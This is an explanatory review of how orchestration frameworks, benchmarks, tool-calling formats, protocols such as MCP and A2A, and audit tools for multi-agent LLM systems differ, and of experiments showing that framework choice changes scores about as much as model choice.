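# The fragmentation of audit tools, benchmarks and orchestration frameworks for multi-agent LLM systems

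## Agents, orchestration frameworks, benchmarks and audit tools

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search function or a database query, reads the result, and produces the next step. In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages, or read and write shared data, until they finish it. Developers build these systems with one set of software tools, researchers test them with another, and auditors examine their behaviour with a third. The three sets rarely describe tasks, record runs or compute scores in the same way.

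Developers build multi-agent systems with orchestration frameworks, which determine when each agent acts, what text it receives and how it calls its tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are well-known examples, some closer to a flow chart and others to a conversation. The framework supplies part of the harness, which is everything around the model in a running agent: prompts, memory, tool handling, retries and limits. Many papers call this a scaffold. Two teams using the same framework can have different harnesses because each team writes its own prompts and sets its own limits.

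A benchmark is a testing tool made up of a fixed set of tasks, an environment and a scoring rule. The environment is whatever the agents act on, such as files, websites, machines or simulated users. The evaluator is the program, model or person that scores a run.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark task is to book a trip from Lisbon to Vienna for two people, from 8 to 11 May, for at most 900 euros in total, in a hotel with free cancellation. A developer has built a system of three agents for such requests. The planner searches for flights and hotels and writes an itinerary. The booker makes the reservations. The checker compares the reservations with the request and either approves them or returns the itinerary to the planner.

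The framework runs the three agents in order. For the first handover, it needs a rule that determines what passes from the planner to the booker. This could be the planner's whole conversation, only the final itinerary, or a structured record with fields for dates, prices and cancellation terms. The booker's prompt has to match that choice. If the prompt refers to a field for cancellation terms that the planner's output lacks, the booker works without those terms, and the software may not report an error.

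The benchmark supplies the environment the booker works in, here a simulated airline, a simulated hotel database and a simulated customer who answers questions. The environments in real benchmarks vary widely. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common benchmark interface, compares four: WebArena runs private copies of websites, OSWorld runs a full desktop operating system, SWE-bench uses a software repository, and GAIA sends agents to the live internet.

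This second handover connects two pieces of software by different authors, the benchmark and the framework. The benchmark needs a way to start the three-agent system, deliver the request and detect that the agents have finished. The framework needs the names of the booking tools, the arguments they take, the form of their results and a channel to the simulated customer. An adapter is the code that translates between the two. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation library whose adapter requires only two functions, one to run the agent and one to return its messages. The adapter is this small because an agent system may be a call to a Python library, a command-line program or a remote service, and any stronger assumption about its internals would exclude some systems. The paper acknowledges that some frameworks need adapters with more code, since frameworks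 handle memory, tool calls and simultaneous execution differently.

Once the agents stop, the evaluator scores the run. For the trip, a short program could query the simulated databases for two seats on each flight and one room for three nights, with free cancellation and a total of no more than 900 euros. Whoever writes that program must know where the system leaves its result and what counts as a result. If the checker's last message reads "trip booked" but the hotel database holds only a provisional reservation, a program that reads the database will fail the run, while a language model that reads only the message may well pass it. The evaluator also needs a rule for faults that the agents did not cause, such as the simulated hotel server crashing halfway through. The library of Emde and colleagues has separate error types for the agent, the environment and the simulated user, and counts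 only the agent errors against the score.

The run produces a trace, a record of its messages, tool calls, results, times and costs. An audit tool reads the trace to establish how the agents behaved. For this last handover, the tool needs a record of which agent wrote each message, which agents received it, and which tool call followed from it. It also needs the original request and the agents' instructions as a standard for judging their behaviour. A trace that merges the three agents into a single conversation may contain the full text of every message but lack most of this information. The information may also be stored differently from one trace to another. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes an evaluation tool of that name, notes that existing evaluation frameworks differ in how they represent metrics, traces, execution settings and comparisons.

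### Why several agents need more than a final score

Suppose the trip fails because the hotel does not allow free cancellation. The planner may have overlooked this requirement, or recorded it only for it to be missing from the handover message. The booker may have received the requirement and chosen a cheaper rate anyway, or the checker may have caught the mistake and the booker never acted on the correction. The evaluator returns zero in all four cases, although a developer would fix each in a different place.

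Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They argue that final accuracy shows that a system failed, but not whether the cause was an agent's first reasoning, the influence of other agents, a failed attempt at recovery or the way the group combined its answers. They also allow a failed run to have several labels, since it may begin with misused evidence, continue with a weak objection and end in premature agreement. They study debates, in which agents discuss the same question over several rounds. The agents in the trip example divide the work instead, so the typical errors may differ, but they are just as hard to locate.

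Multi-agent systems are difficult to audit partly because each agent has its own message history, whereas one history is usually enough for a single agent. The booker has its own instructions and whatever the planner passed on, which may not include the customer's original words. To judge the booker's choice of hotel, an auditor has to reconstruct what text the booker had when it chose. Emde and colleagues therefore record a separate history for each agent, containing only the messages that agent could see.

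Shared state can also cause an agent to act on outdated information. If the three agents keep the itinerary and the remaining budget in a common file, the booker might read it just before the planner replaces a flight the checker objected to, and then pay for the old flight. Each agent would have acted correctly on the information it had. Only a trace that records the order of reads and writes to the file would show what went wrong.

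Errors can also gain credibility as they pass from one agent to the next. If the planner writes 9 May instead of 8 May, the booker receives the wrong date as an instruction. A checker that compares the reservation with the itinerary, rather than with the customer's request, will then confirm the wrong date. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a classification by Cemri and colleagues that places such cases under inter-agent misalignment, a category that covers breakdowns in the flow of information, conflicting assumptions and incomplete context.

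A benchmark score can hide coordination problems even when a run succeeds. If the booker reserved two hotels, exchanged forty messages with the planner and then cancelled one, the final database may still be correct and the score perfect. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists what single-agent benchmarks don't measure when researchers apply them to groups: coordination quality, communication overhead, redundant work, recovery after one agent fails, and the loss of performance as the group grows.

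### Two meanings of "audit"

The word "audit" has two senses in this field. In one, an agent audit examines how an agent system behaved, usually from its trace, and not only whether the task succeeded. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a framework that assesses a run stage by stage, checking whether the agent's instructions remained intact, how it planned, what it retrieved from memory, how it used tools, whether the evidence supported its statements, and whether it behaved securely and consistently. The paper leaves systems of cooperating agents to future work. *A²E* (2026), which describes another auditing engine, distinguishes outcome evaluation, which determines whether the agent completed the task, from trajectory evaluation, which examines how it got there.

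A benchmark audit checks the test itself for faulty tasks, answers, environments or scoring rules. An agent benchmark combines written instructions, reference programs that produce the correct answer, evaluation scripts and packaged environments. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) explains that agent benchmarks need auditing because a mistake in any of these components, or a mismatch between two of them, can distort the score. The paper introduces BenchGuard, which uses language models to check the components against one another.

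An agent audit and a benchmark audit can produce different findings about the same run. Suppose the customer's 900-euro limit for the trip excludes the local tourist tax, but the evaluation script includes it. If the agents book a trip for 890 euros plus 20 euros of tax, the script fails them. An agent audit would find nothing wrong with their conduct, while a benchmark audit would find the fault in the script. Both audits might start from the same trace, since BenchGuard can take agents' solutions and traces as additional evidence. A tool's name does not reliably indicate which audit it performs. The A²E engine also organises and runs benchmarks, and AuditKIT is mainly software for benchmarking, judging and comparing.

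### Two common protocols, MCP and A2A

Common standards cover some of the translation at these handovers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. Its specification distinguishes hosts (the applications that contain the model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers, which offer tools, data and prompt templates. In the trip example, the hotel database would sit behind a server. The booker's client requests the list of tools, receives an entry for booking a room with its arguments, and sends a call with the tool's name and the dates. According to the release post for the July 2026 version, each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and the protocol no longer keeps a session. A server that has to remember a half-finished reservation issues an explicit reference, which the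 model passes back with its next call. The specification does not define benchmark tasks, scores, or budgets of steps, tokens or money. (The extension called Tasks is for tool calls that take a long time.) When Lacoste and colleagues built a benchmark interface on top of MCP, they had to add functions to evaluate a run, reset the environment and close it. MCP does not guarantee a usable trace either. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), which examined the November 2025 version, points out that the protocol defines no tamper-evident log and no way to replay a run, so whether a run can be audited depends on the implementation.

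Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common way for agents to send each other tasks and results. Google published it in April 2025, its first stable version followed in March 2026, and it has shared a host organisation with MCP since August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives an example close to the trip, in which a travel-planning agent works with separate agents for flights, hotels and activities. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card states what an agent can do and how to reach it; a Task is a unit of delegated work with an identifier and a state; a Message carries content; and an Artifact is what the task produced. If the booker belonged to an outside travel company, the planner would read its card, send the itinerary and follow the task through states such as "working" or "input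 required" until it reached "completed". The booker reports that state itself, so a reservation for the wrong week can also be marked "completed". A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so neither the planner nor an auditor who has only the A2A messages can see the booker's tools, memory, model or plan. An official extension adds identifiers that link related messages across systems, but Kang and Diponegoro note that it defines neither a tamper-evident log nor replay. Benchmark tasks, scoring rules and spending limits are again outside the protocol. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), for example, a separate assessor agent communicates over A2A, but its own rules determine how tasks are run and scored.

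### What a published score refers to

The system under test is whatever a score is attributed to. It can be a model inside a fixed harness, or a complete agent system with its framework, prompts and division of roles. Published results do not always specify which. Emde and colleagues object to the usual practice of reporting a model's name and a percentage, because it combines the model's ability with the effect of the framework around it. They have an interest in this criticism because their library is designed to separate the two, but the ambiguity exists with or without their library.

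Suppose two hypothetical groups publish results on trip booking. The first group's system completed 70 of 100 trips, and the second's completed 55. The first group used a newer model and LangGraph, and its evaluator read the final messages. The second used CrewAI, allowed half as many tool calls, and had an evaluator that queried the database. Readers cannot tell from the two results how much each difference contributed to the gap. Meiklejohn gives a case from the literature on ChatDev and MetaGPT, two multi-agent systems that write software. ChatDev's paper claims 88 percent on executability, and MetaGPT's paper claims 41 percent. Because the benchmarks, metrics and criteria all differ, the field has no standard way to settle the contradiction.

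Much of the evidence on this fragmentation comes from people who build one of the competing tools. Much of it also concerns single agents, which limits what it can establish about multi-agent systems. The practical question throughout is whether a reader who sees two different published scores can tell if the difference came from the model, the framework, the benchmark or the evaluator.

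## Where the interfaces of frameworks and benchmarks differ

The tools' code and documentation reveal some of the differences behind two conflicting scores before anyone runs an agent. They show how a framework passes information between agents, which actions a benchmark's environment accepts, and which tool calls the software connecting the two recognises.

### Three kinds of framework

*Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) sorts nine frameworks by architecture. Its definition of a framework includes an environment of its own, meaning a state that all the agents share, with rules for how it changes, but eight of the nine don't have one.

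LangGraph, n8n and Langflow are graph-based. The developer defines a directed graph whose nodes are agents or other pieces of software, and a run can only follow the graph's edges. For the trip to Vienna, edges would lead from the planner to the booker, from the booker to the checker, and from the checker back to the planner. The graph may contain loops or a hierarchy, but it stays fixed while the system runs. Information moves along the edges as changes to a stored state, so the booker receives fields in a record instead of a message from the planner. A tool can be a node, which executes whenever the run reaches it, or a function that an agent may call within the limits of the graph. These frameworks provide a searchable long-term memory and a limited record of the current run, and leave other kinds of memory to the developer.

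CrewAI, AutoGen, OpenAI's agent SDK, Agno and OpenAgents are role-based. The developer describes each agent's role and goal in ordinary language, and the agents' planning and delegation determine the order of work. The agents usually form a pipeline, or a manager with several workers. Each role has its own tools, and the agent chooses when to use them. Agents share information through task assignments, intermediate results and reports, with little exchange between workers. Memory here also works by search, though some of these frameworks add attached documents and a store of facts about particular people or things.

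Concordia, from Google DeepMind, is the only simulation-style framework of the nine, a category Orogat and colleagues call "generative agent-based modeling". Each agent describes what it intends to do, and a controller called the Game Master works out the result, updates the shared world and gives the agents new observations. The agents don't message each other or call tools. Long-term memory is text that belongs to the environment, not to any one agent.

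A benchmark's hotel database would therefore go in a different place in each kind of framework. In LangGraph it could be a node or a function, and in CrewAI it would be on the booker's list of tools. In Concordia the booker cannot call the database, so the Game Master would have to access it. An adapter for Concordia would also have to reconcile the framework's environment with the benchmark's. Graph-based and role-based frameworks don't have this problem because they keep no world state of their own. Because of these differences, the same handover may appear in the traces as a changed field, a task assignment or an observation.

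The three classes are coarse. Orogat and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks of different kinds share many mechanisms, such as search-based storage. They put AutoGen in the same role-based class as CrewAI and describe role-based frameworks as generally lacking support for negotiation over several turns, although AutoGen's developers introduced it as a framework for conversations among agents. The third class has only one example. Emde and colleagues instead classify frameworks by whether they keep state between steps, whether the control flow can change during a run, whether communication is centralised, and whether agents write tool calls as structured data or as program code. Researchers therefore have no agreed list of framework types to compare.

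### Four benchmarks and their environments

Benchmarks differ just as much in what they require of an agent system. The table below gives the practical details from Lacoste and colleagues' comparison of WebArena, SWE-bench, OSWorld and GAIA.

| Benchmark | Hosting | Available actions | Reset | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | One virtual machine with a set of websites that all tasks share | Basic browser control, which most teams replace with their own | Slow, since it involves the whole virtual machine | Waiting for resets |
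| SWE-bench | A small container for each task | A fixed command line | A new container for each task | Disk traffic from building and downloading containers |
| OSWorld | A virtual machine with a full desktop | Mouse and keyboard actions at screen coordinates | Return to a saved snapshot for each task | At least 20 GB of memory per agent, and heavy disk use |
| GAIA | Files for download, plus the live internet | None; users build their own tools | None for the live internet | Search quotas and the cost of model calls |

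Lacoste and colleagues rate the integration effort as high for WebArena and GAIA. WebArena comes with a lot of infrastructure, so a team has to work out its network settings and build a way for the agent to read the pages. Teams using GAIA have to write their own search tool and document reader because it provides so little. They rate the effort as moderate for SWE-bench, where agents use an ordinary command line, and for OSWorld, where the main difficulty is turning what the model sees on the screen into the right mouse action.

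A developer who wants to test one agent system on all four benchmarks needs four sets of tools, with prompts that describe them and limits that suit them. Each benchmark then tests a somewhat different harness, even if the model and the division of roles stay the same. These differences are especially hard to control on GAIA because two teams may write search tools of very different quality and report their results under the same benchmark name.

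Results can also depend on whether the environment is reset between tasks. WebArena's tasks share one set of websites, so an order placed in one task can remain in the shop when the next begins, unless the team restores the machine in between. The benchmark's developers recommend running the tasks one after another. Live websites can change even if no one edits the benchmark. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BrowseComp, a web research benchmark whose successor replaced live search with a fixed collection of pages.

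The comparison mostly assumes one agent per task, and using several agents complicates it. If the planner and the booker work on one OSWorld desktop, they share a mouse pointer and have to take turns. If each has its own desktop, the system needs at least 40 GB of memory and the agents no longer see the same files. The benchmark's interface does not specify which arrangement is correct, so whoever writes the adapter has to choose.

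How a benchmark is hosted also determines which evaluation platforms can run it. Harbor, a platform for running agents in containers, starts a separate container for each task. According to Lacoste and colleagues, it does not manage services that several tasks share, so its catalogue of more than 46 adapters lacks benchmarks such as WebArena and OSWorld. They propose their own interface, so they have a reason to stress such gaps, but readers can check the facts about hosting and actions in the four benchmarks' code.

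### One tool definition in three formats

Before an agent can act on an environment, the harness must describe the available tools to the model. Each definition contains a tool's name, purpose and arguments, usually in JSON Schema, a common notation for structured data. Suppose a tool called `book_room` takes a hotel, an arrival date and an optional rate, which can be "flexible" or "cheapest". In plain JSON Schema, the author lists the hotel and arrival date as required fields and leaves the rate off that list.

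This definition fails in OpenAI's strict mode, a setting that makes the model's calls follow the schema reliably. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, strict mode requires every argument to be listed as required and every object to forbid additional fields. The author can keep the rate effectively optional by making it a required field that can be `null`. The model then has to include the rate field in every call, even when no rate is chosen. A hotel tool that checks only whether the field is present would therefore treat every booking as one with a chosen rate.

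Even OpenAI's own interfaces can apply different rules to the same tool definition. If the definition omits the strict setting, Chat Completions treats the schema as a guide that the model follows as best it can. Responses first tries to convert the schema to strict mode, and falls back to the looser rule if that fails. Chat Completions also nests the tool's name and arguments one level deeper. OpenAI accepts tool calls from GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, only through Responses, so a benchmark with a harness for Chat Completions needs new code to test that model with tools.

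For Google's Gemini models, the definition goes inside a list called `functionDeclarations`. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* describes the format as compatible with OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services. The examples in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* contain neither a strict setting nor a ban on additional fields. Gemini returns the arguments as an object, whereas OpenAI returns them as a string that the harness has to decode.

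Developers who run open-weight models on their own machines often use vLLM, a program that serves such models to other software. It accepts tool definitions in OpenAI's format, but whether it enforces their schemas depends on the settings. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, it enforces the schema when the harness requires a tool call. When the model can choose between a call and an ordinary answer, vLLM enforces the schema only if at least one tool has the strict setting and the parser supports that setting. Otherwise, the parser looks for a call in the model's unconstrained text, and the arguments may be malformed.

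| | OpenAI, strict mode | Gemini | vLLM, model free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optional rate | Required, but may be null | Left off the required list | Left off the list, or written as for OpenAI if the tool is strict |
| Additional fields | The definition must forbid them | No ban in Google's examples | The definition should forbid them if the tool is strict |
| Returned arguments | Text to decode | An object | Text to decode, after a parser has found the call |

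The rule has also changed between versions of vLLM. According to the documentation of another version, vLLM offers no enforcement when the model is free to choose. In *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting*, a thread on the project's forum, a user named Kevin reported that one version rejected any definition containing the strict field. A forum thread is weak evidence, but the official pages alone show that a result from a locally served model depends on the server version.

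Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface returns an error for an argument that is an open dictionary, meaning a set of named values whose names the programmer has not fixed in advance, while Gemini and locally served models accept it. OpenAI's current guide suggests that this problem is limited to strict mode, which bans additional fields, and doesn't affect the looser mode. Zhu and colleagues also note that OpenAI and Gemini restrict tool names, for instance to 64 characters without spaces, while local servers often don't. A programmer can fix these problems easily, but each fix changes the text that the model receives, and a multi-agent system may need several at once. If the planner runs on Gemini and the booker on a local model, the same hotel tool needs two definitions within a single run.

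### Which tool calls count

The parser matters because model families format their calls differently. Some produce structured data, while others produce a line of Python such as `book_room(hotel='Central', rate='flexible')`. vLLM has a separate parser for each family or format, and whoever starts the server picks one. If the parser is for the wrong format, a correct call can remain ordinary text, and the harness would record that the agent never tried to book anything.

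Even with the right parser, some problems remain, and vLLM lists known faults for individual models. One template for Mistral models raises an error unless each call's identifier has exactly nine digits. vLLM generates longer identifiers, so the project supplies a modified template that shortens them. Llama 3 models sometimes write a list as a string. The parser for Python-style calls cannot handle a reply that contains both an explanation and a call, so a model that explains its bookings before making them would be at a disadvantage even if it chose the right hotel.

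Harnesses can handle the same failed call in different ways. Suppose the booker leaves out a closing quotation mark. One harness might end the run, and the evaluator would record a failure. Another might return an error message to the booker and count the attempt against its step limit. A third might repeat the request without recording the first attempt, so the trace would show a booking with no errors. Zhu and colleagues point out that frameworks also differ in how they write failed calls into an agent's memory, and that some mark them so that the agent can recognise the error and recover.

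Step limits are hard to compare across frameworks. Emde and colleagues found that some frameworks count a tool call and its result as one step, while others count them as two. A limit of 20 steps would therefore allow 20 calls in one framework and 10 in another, so they had to convert the limits for their own experiments. Frameworks can also restrict which actions an agent can choose. In their setup, smolagents forced the agent to call a tool at every step.

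Zhu and colleagues describe prompts that run normally through OpenAI's interface but that Microsoft's Azure service rejects under its content policy before they reach the model, even when the model is from the same family. An evaluator that checks only whether the task was finished would count this as the agent's failure. Zhu and colleagues ask for published results to state the retry policy, the resource budget, and the versions of the harness and the model interface. Their argument is about attributing scores to models, and most of their examples involve single agents, but in a system with three agents, a rejected request from any one of them can stop the work.

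### A comparison of twelve evaluation libraries

Developers write evaluation libraries partly to handle these differences in one place. Emde and colleagues compare twelve of them, including their own MASEval, rating each of eight features as present, partial or absent. The features include multi-agent support, comparison of whole systems instead of models alone, adapters for any framework, ready-made benchmarks, and traces that cover the intermediate steps.

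In the table comparing twelve libraries, MASEval has all eight features, and no other library has more than four. Only MASEval and MARBLE, the software behind the MultiAgentBench benchmark, receive full marks for multi-agent support; seven libraries receive partial marks and three receive none. MARBLE loses marks elsewhere because it limits how agents can connect and requires developers to build them in its own way, which rules out systems written in LangGraph or CrewAI. Five of the twelve libraries include no ready-made benchmarks, and several of these, such as Arize Phoenix and TruLens, are mainly tools for monitoring systems in use.

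Emde and colleagues chose the features and assigned the ratings, and they develop a competing library, MASEval. They define multi-agent support as built-in coordination of agents together with a separate trace and message history for each agent, which closely matches MASEval's design. A team that wanted many benchmarks or a finished dashboard would have picked other features. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that MASEval offers no ready-made dashboards and needs more manual work than libraries that cover the whole process.

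The paper's ratings depend heavily on the raters' interpretation. Its table gives Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, partial marks for multi-agent support. But according to the text, Inspect's "solver", the component that works through a task, has "no notion of multiple cooperating agents", which makes separate traces for each agent difficult. The two statements are compatible if "partial" means that users can add the missing parts themselves. The criticism is best read as a competitor's claim about one component of Inspect as of 1 December 2025, the date of the version cited, and not as an established limit of the framework. The table also rates HAL, a leaderboard project with its own evaluation software, as partial, although the text describes it as limited to single agents.

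### The cost of connecting them

A team with several agent systems and several benchmarks may need an adapter for every pair, a burden that Lacoste and colleagues call the "integration tax". Testing an agent on five benchmarks often requires five pieces of connecting code, and a researcher who switches to another evaluation framework may have to start again. Lacoste and colleagues count more than 300 agent benchmarks and expect twice as many by the end of 2026. They base their argument about the integration tax on experience with such work, not on a measurement of the hours it takes.

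In one of the few numerical estimates, Emde and colleagues rewrote two benchmarks in MASEval and compared the lines of code with the originals. τ²-bench tests agents in conversation with a simulated user. Its interface code, which connects the parts into a runnable program, shrank by 83 percent, from 1,982 lines to 343. ConVerse tests whether an agent resists attacks from another agent in conversation. Its interface code shrank by 91 percent, from 778 lines to 71.

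The code that defines the benchmarks, including tasks, environments and evaluators, shrank much less evenly, from 6,822 lines to 3,450 for τ²-bench but only from 1,320 to 1,283 for ConVerse. The paper attributes the gap to the original τ²-bench mixing the code for running a task into the definitions of its components, which ConVerse had kept separate. Part of the reduction therefore comes from reorganizing τ²-bench. In total, the code shrank by 57 percent for τ²-bench and 35 percent for ConVerse.

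These figures are a small basis for a general claim. They cover two of the seven benchmarks that MASEval supports, and the paper classes one of them, τ²-bench, as a single-agent benchmark. MASEval's developers did both the rewriting and the counting. They left out data and prompt templates and adjusted for formatting, comments and code for side experiments, which are reasonable choices but involve judgement. The comparison covers the code that a benchmark needs on top of MASEval, but someone also has to maintain the library's shared code. A line count is also a poor guide to effort, since a short adapter can take days to get right if the documentation is wrong.

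The saving also depends on whether an adapter already exists. MASEval has built-in adapters for smolagents, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and CAMEL. LangGraph is the only one of these among the nine frameworks that Orogat and colleagues examined, so a team using CrewAI or AutoGen would have to write its own adapter. MASEval's developers have tested the library with up to five agents.

To find out whether any of these differences changes a score, researchers have to run the same tasks with the same model and change only the framework, because comparing code and documentation cannot show this. Strict mode makes no difference to a model that always fills in the rate correctly, and a missing library feature does not matter to a team that never uses it. But even the wording of an error message might determine whether the booker tries again or gives up.

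## Experiments that change only the orchestration framework

An error message had this kind of effect when Emde and colleagues used MASEval to run the same agent designs in three frameworks. They paired smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex with each of three models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested all nine pairs on every task in two subject areas from each of three benchmarks, which gave 27 combinations of framework, model and benchmark, with a score for each subject area and 54 scores in total.

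MACS gives groups of agents business tasks, here from travel and mortgage lending, and awards partial credit for the goals they reach. The ConVerse score is the share of attacks an agent resists, here in conversations about travel planning and real estate. The third benchmark, *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), scores task completion and uses milestones to rate how well agents collaborate or compete. Emde and colleagues used only the completion rate for its research tasks and a scaled task score for its bargaining tasks, so their results don't include the milestone ratings.

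### What stayed fixed and what varied

Every condition used the same tool definitions, arrangement of agents, simulated users, scoring, and limits on turns and steps. Gemini 3.0 Flash acted as judge, simulated environment and attacker throughout. Each framework kept its own system prompts, error handling and way of presenting tools to the model. Emde and colleagues left these defaults in place because they wanted to know what a developer gets by building the same design in the usual way in each framework.

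The experiment compares the frameworks with their default settings, including their system prompts. If a developer copied the smolagents system prompt into LlamaIndex, part of the gap between them might disappear, but the experiment cannot show how much.

MASEval's two-function adapter suits this purpose because it does not standardize prompts or retries, so differences in them affect the score. Researchers can also use the messages it returns to look for the cause of an odd result.

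### The MACS travel scores by hand

The nine travel scores from MACS show how the paper compares frameworks with models. A range is the best score minus the worst.

| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Haiku 4.5 | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 84.0 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 30.6 |
| LangGraph | 85.8 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 25.0 |
| LlamaIndex | 74.7 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 15.2 |
| Range across frameworks | 11.1 | 11.2 | 30.9 | |

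The three ranges in the bottom row, where the framework changes and the model stays the same, average 17.7 points. The three in the right-hand column, where the model changes within one framework, average 23.6 points. Emde and colleagues repeat this for all six subject areas and average the results, which gives 12.4 points across frameworks and 14.2 across models. Frameworks had the larger range in two areas, travel planning in ConVerse and research in MultiAgentBench. They conclude that, among models of similar capability, the choice of framework matters about as much as the choice of model.

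In the table, Haiku 4.5 leads GPT-5-mini by 30.6 points with smolagents but trails it by 11.5 points with LlamaIndex. A research group that tested both models in only one of these frameworks would report a clear winner, but which model won would depend on the framework.

The effect is uneven across models. Haiku accounts for more than half of the 17.7-point average, while the other two models' scores change by about 11 points each. The overall average of 12.4 combines four kinds of score: partial credit, resisted attacks, completed tasks and bargaining results. All nine research scores lie between 92 and 100, which leaves little room for a framework or a model to make a difference.

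The three models are all mid-priced and fast, and the paper acknowledges that adding a much stronger one would probably have widened the range across models. Gemini also judged its own runs and, in ConVerse, defended against an attacker running on the same model. This was the same in every framework, so it mainly affects the comparison between models.

### One tool call, 23 times

Emde and colleagues read the smolagents traces from MACS to find out why GPT-5-mini and Haiku reacted so differently to the same framework. GPT-5-mini responded to smolagents' compulsory tool calls by asking the simulated customer one clarifying question after another. MACS allows five such questions, after which the agent receives an error for reaching the maximum number of turns. GPT-5-mini misread this error and repeated the call with a reworded question, up to 23 times in one run, instead of continuing with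 the information it had.

The other models didn't do this, and neither did GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks. The failure needed a framework that requires tool calls, a benchmark that limits questions, an ambiguous error message, and a model inclined to keep asking. Nobody tested whether a clearer message, such as an instruction to continue without asking more questions, would have stopped the repetition.

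The paper offers the loop as an explanation for why smolagents scored highest on MACS with Haiku and lowest with GPT-5-mini. The published scores support this only in part. On travel tasks, GPT-5-mini scored almost the same with smolagents as with LangGraph, where the loop did not occur. On mortgage tasks, smolagents was GPT-5-mini's best framework, at 85.8 against 73.7 with LangGraph and 76.7 with LlamaIndex. GPT-5-mini often reached its goals in the end but used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. The clearest harm was this extra token use, which the success rate does not measure.

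### How much of the range could be chance

Three scores will usually differ by chance even if the frameworks perform equally well. A developer who runs one unchanged system three times might get 78, 84 and 81, a range of 6 points. If the scores are independent and vary normally around the same true value, their expected range is 3/√π times their standard deviation, or about 1.7 standard deviations. Averaging many ranges doesn't remove this effect, because ranges are never negative and so can't cancel out.

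Chance alone would produce an average range of 12.4 points if scores had a standard deviation of about 7.3 points from run to run. A benchmark with 30 pass-or-fail tasks and an 80 percent chance of success on each would have that standard deviation, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) is about 0.073. With 300 tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points and the expected range about 4. Partial credit usually reduces the variation further, as do tasks that a system nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

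Repeated runs would show how large the variation was. Emde and colleagues do not report the number of repetitions or any error margins for this experiment, although MASEval can repeat every task. They ran all the models at temperature 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of words. They acknowledge that evaluations of agents are noisy, and ask readers to look at the overall pattern rather than individual rankings. But that pattern is a similarity between two average ranges, which noise alone would also produce because it affects the table's rows and columns equally.

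Noise is unlikely to explain all the differences between frameworks, however. ConVerse's two subject areas can serve as a rough substitute for repeated runs, and their results largely agree. In the two areas, Gemini resisted 60.0 and 72.2 percent of attacks with LangGraph, 84.8 and 82.4 percent with smolagents, and 93.8 and 100 percent with LlamaIndex. The frameworks ranked in the same order in both areas, with gaps of 34 and 28 points between best and worst. Haiku's weakest framework was smolagents in both areas. Such large and consistent differences are good evidence that a framework's defaults can change how a model responds to attacks.

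The results on MACS are less consistent. With Haiku, the frameworks rank in the same order on travel and mortgages, but with GPT-5-mini, the worst framework on travel is the best on mortgages. This could be a real difference between the two kinds of task, or luck. The same uncertainty applies to any single combination that stands out. In the travel table, smolagents is 5.4 points above the overall average and Haiku is almost exactly average, so one might expect the two together to score about 78, but they scored 90.4. One score per combination is not enough to distinguish a good match between framework and model from a lucky run.

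Another way to reduce the noise is to average each framework's scores over the three models, and each model's scores over the frameworks, before taking the ranges. On the published figures, this gives about 8.5 points for frameworks and 11.8 for models. Averaging also removes real cases in which a framework helps one model and harms another, so these lower numbers measure a slightly different quantity, the gain a developer could expect from a framework without knowing which model will run in it. The framework effect is still sizeable, but the claim that it equals the model effect is weaker.

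### The overhead of "What is 2+2?"

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) keep the model fixed in most experiments and vary one part of the design at a time. The paper is a revised version of the one that sorted frameworks into graph-based, role-based and simulation-style types. Its test suite, MAFBench, puts existing benchmarks behind a common interface and uses the same prompts and stopping rules throughout. They ran most configurations once to save money.

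Each framework sent GPT-4o-mini the question "What is 2+2?" 50 times. Because the question needs no planning, tools or cooperation, the test measured the overhead of the frameworks themselves. The table gives the median time for an answer and the time the framework spent outside the model call.

| | Median time (ms) | Multiple of a direct call | Time outside the model call (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
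| Direct call to the model | 495 | 1 | – |
| OpenAgents | 527 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| LangGraph | 548 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| CrewAI | 741 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Agno | 902 | 1.8 | 365 |
| AutoGen | 964 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI's agent SDK | 1,275 | 2.6 | 20.8 |
| Concordia | 30,564 | 62 | 28,643 |

The last column shows that a high multiple doesn't always mean slow framework code. OpenAI's SDK took 2.6 times as long as a direct call, but its own code accounted for only about 21 milliseconds. Nearly all of the extra time was spent waiting for the model, even though the SDK made a single call with a short prompt. The paper attributes the differences on this question to the frameworks themselves, and its measurements support this for Agno and Concordia. For AutoGen and the OpenAI SDK, they suggest variation in the model service or the connection.

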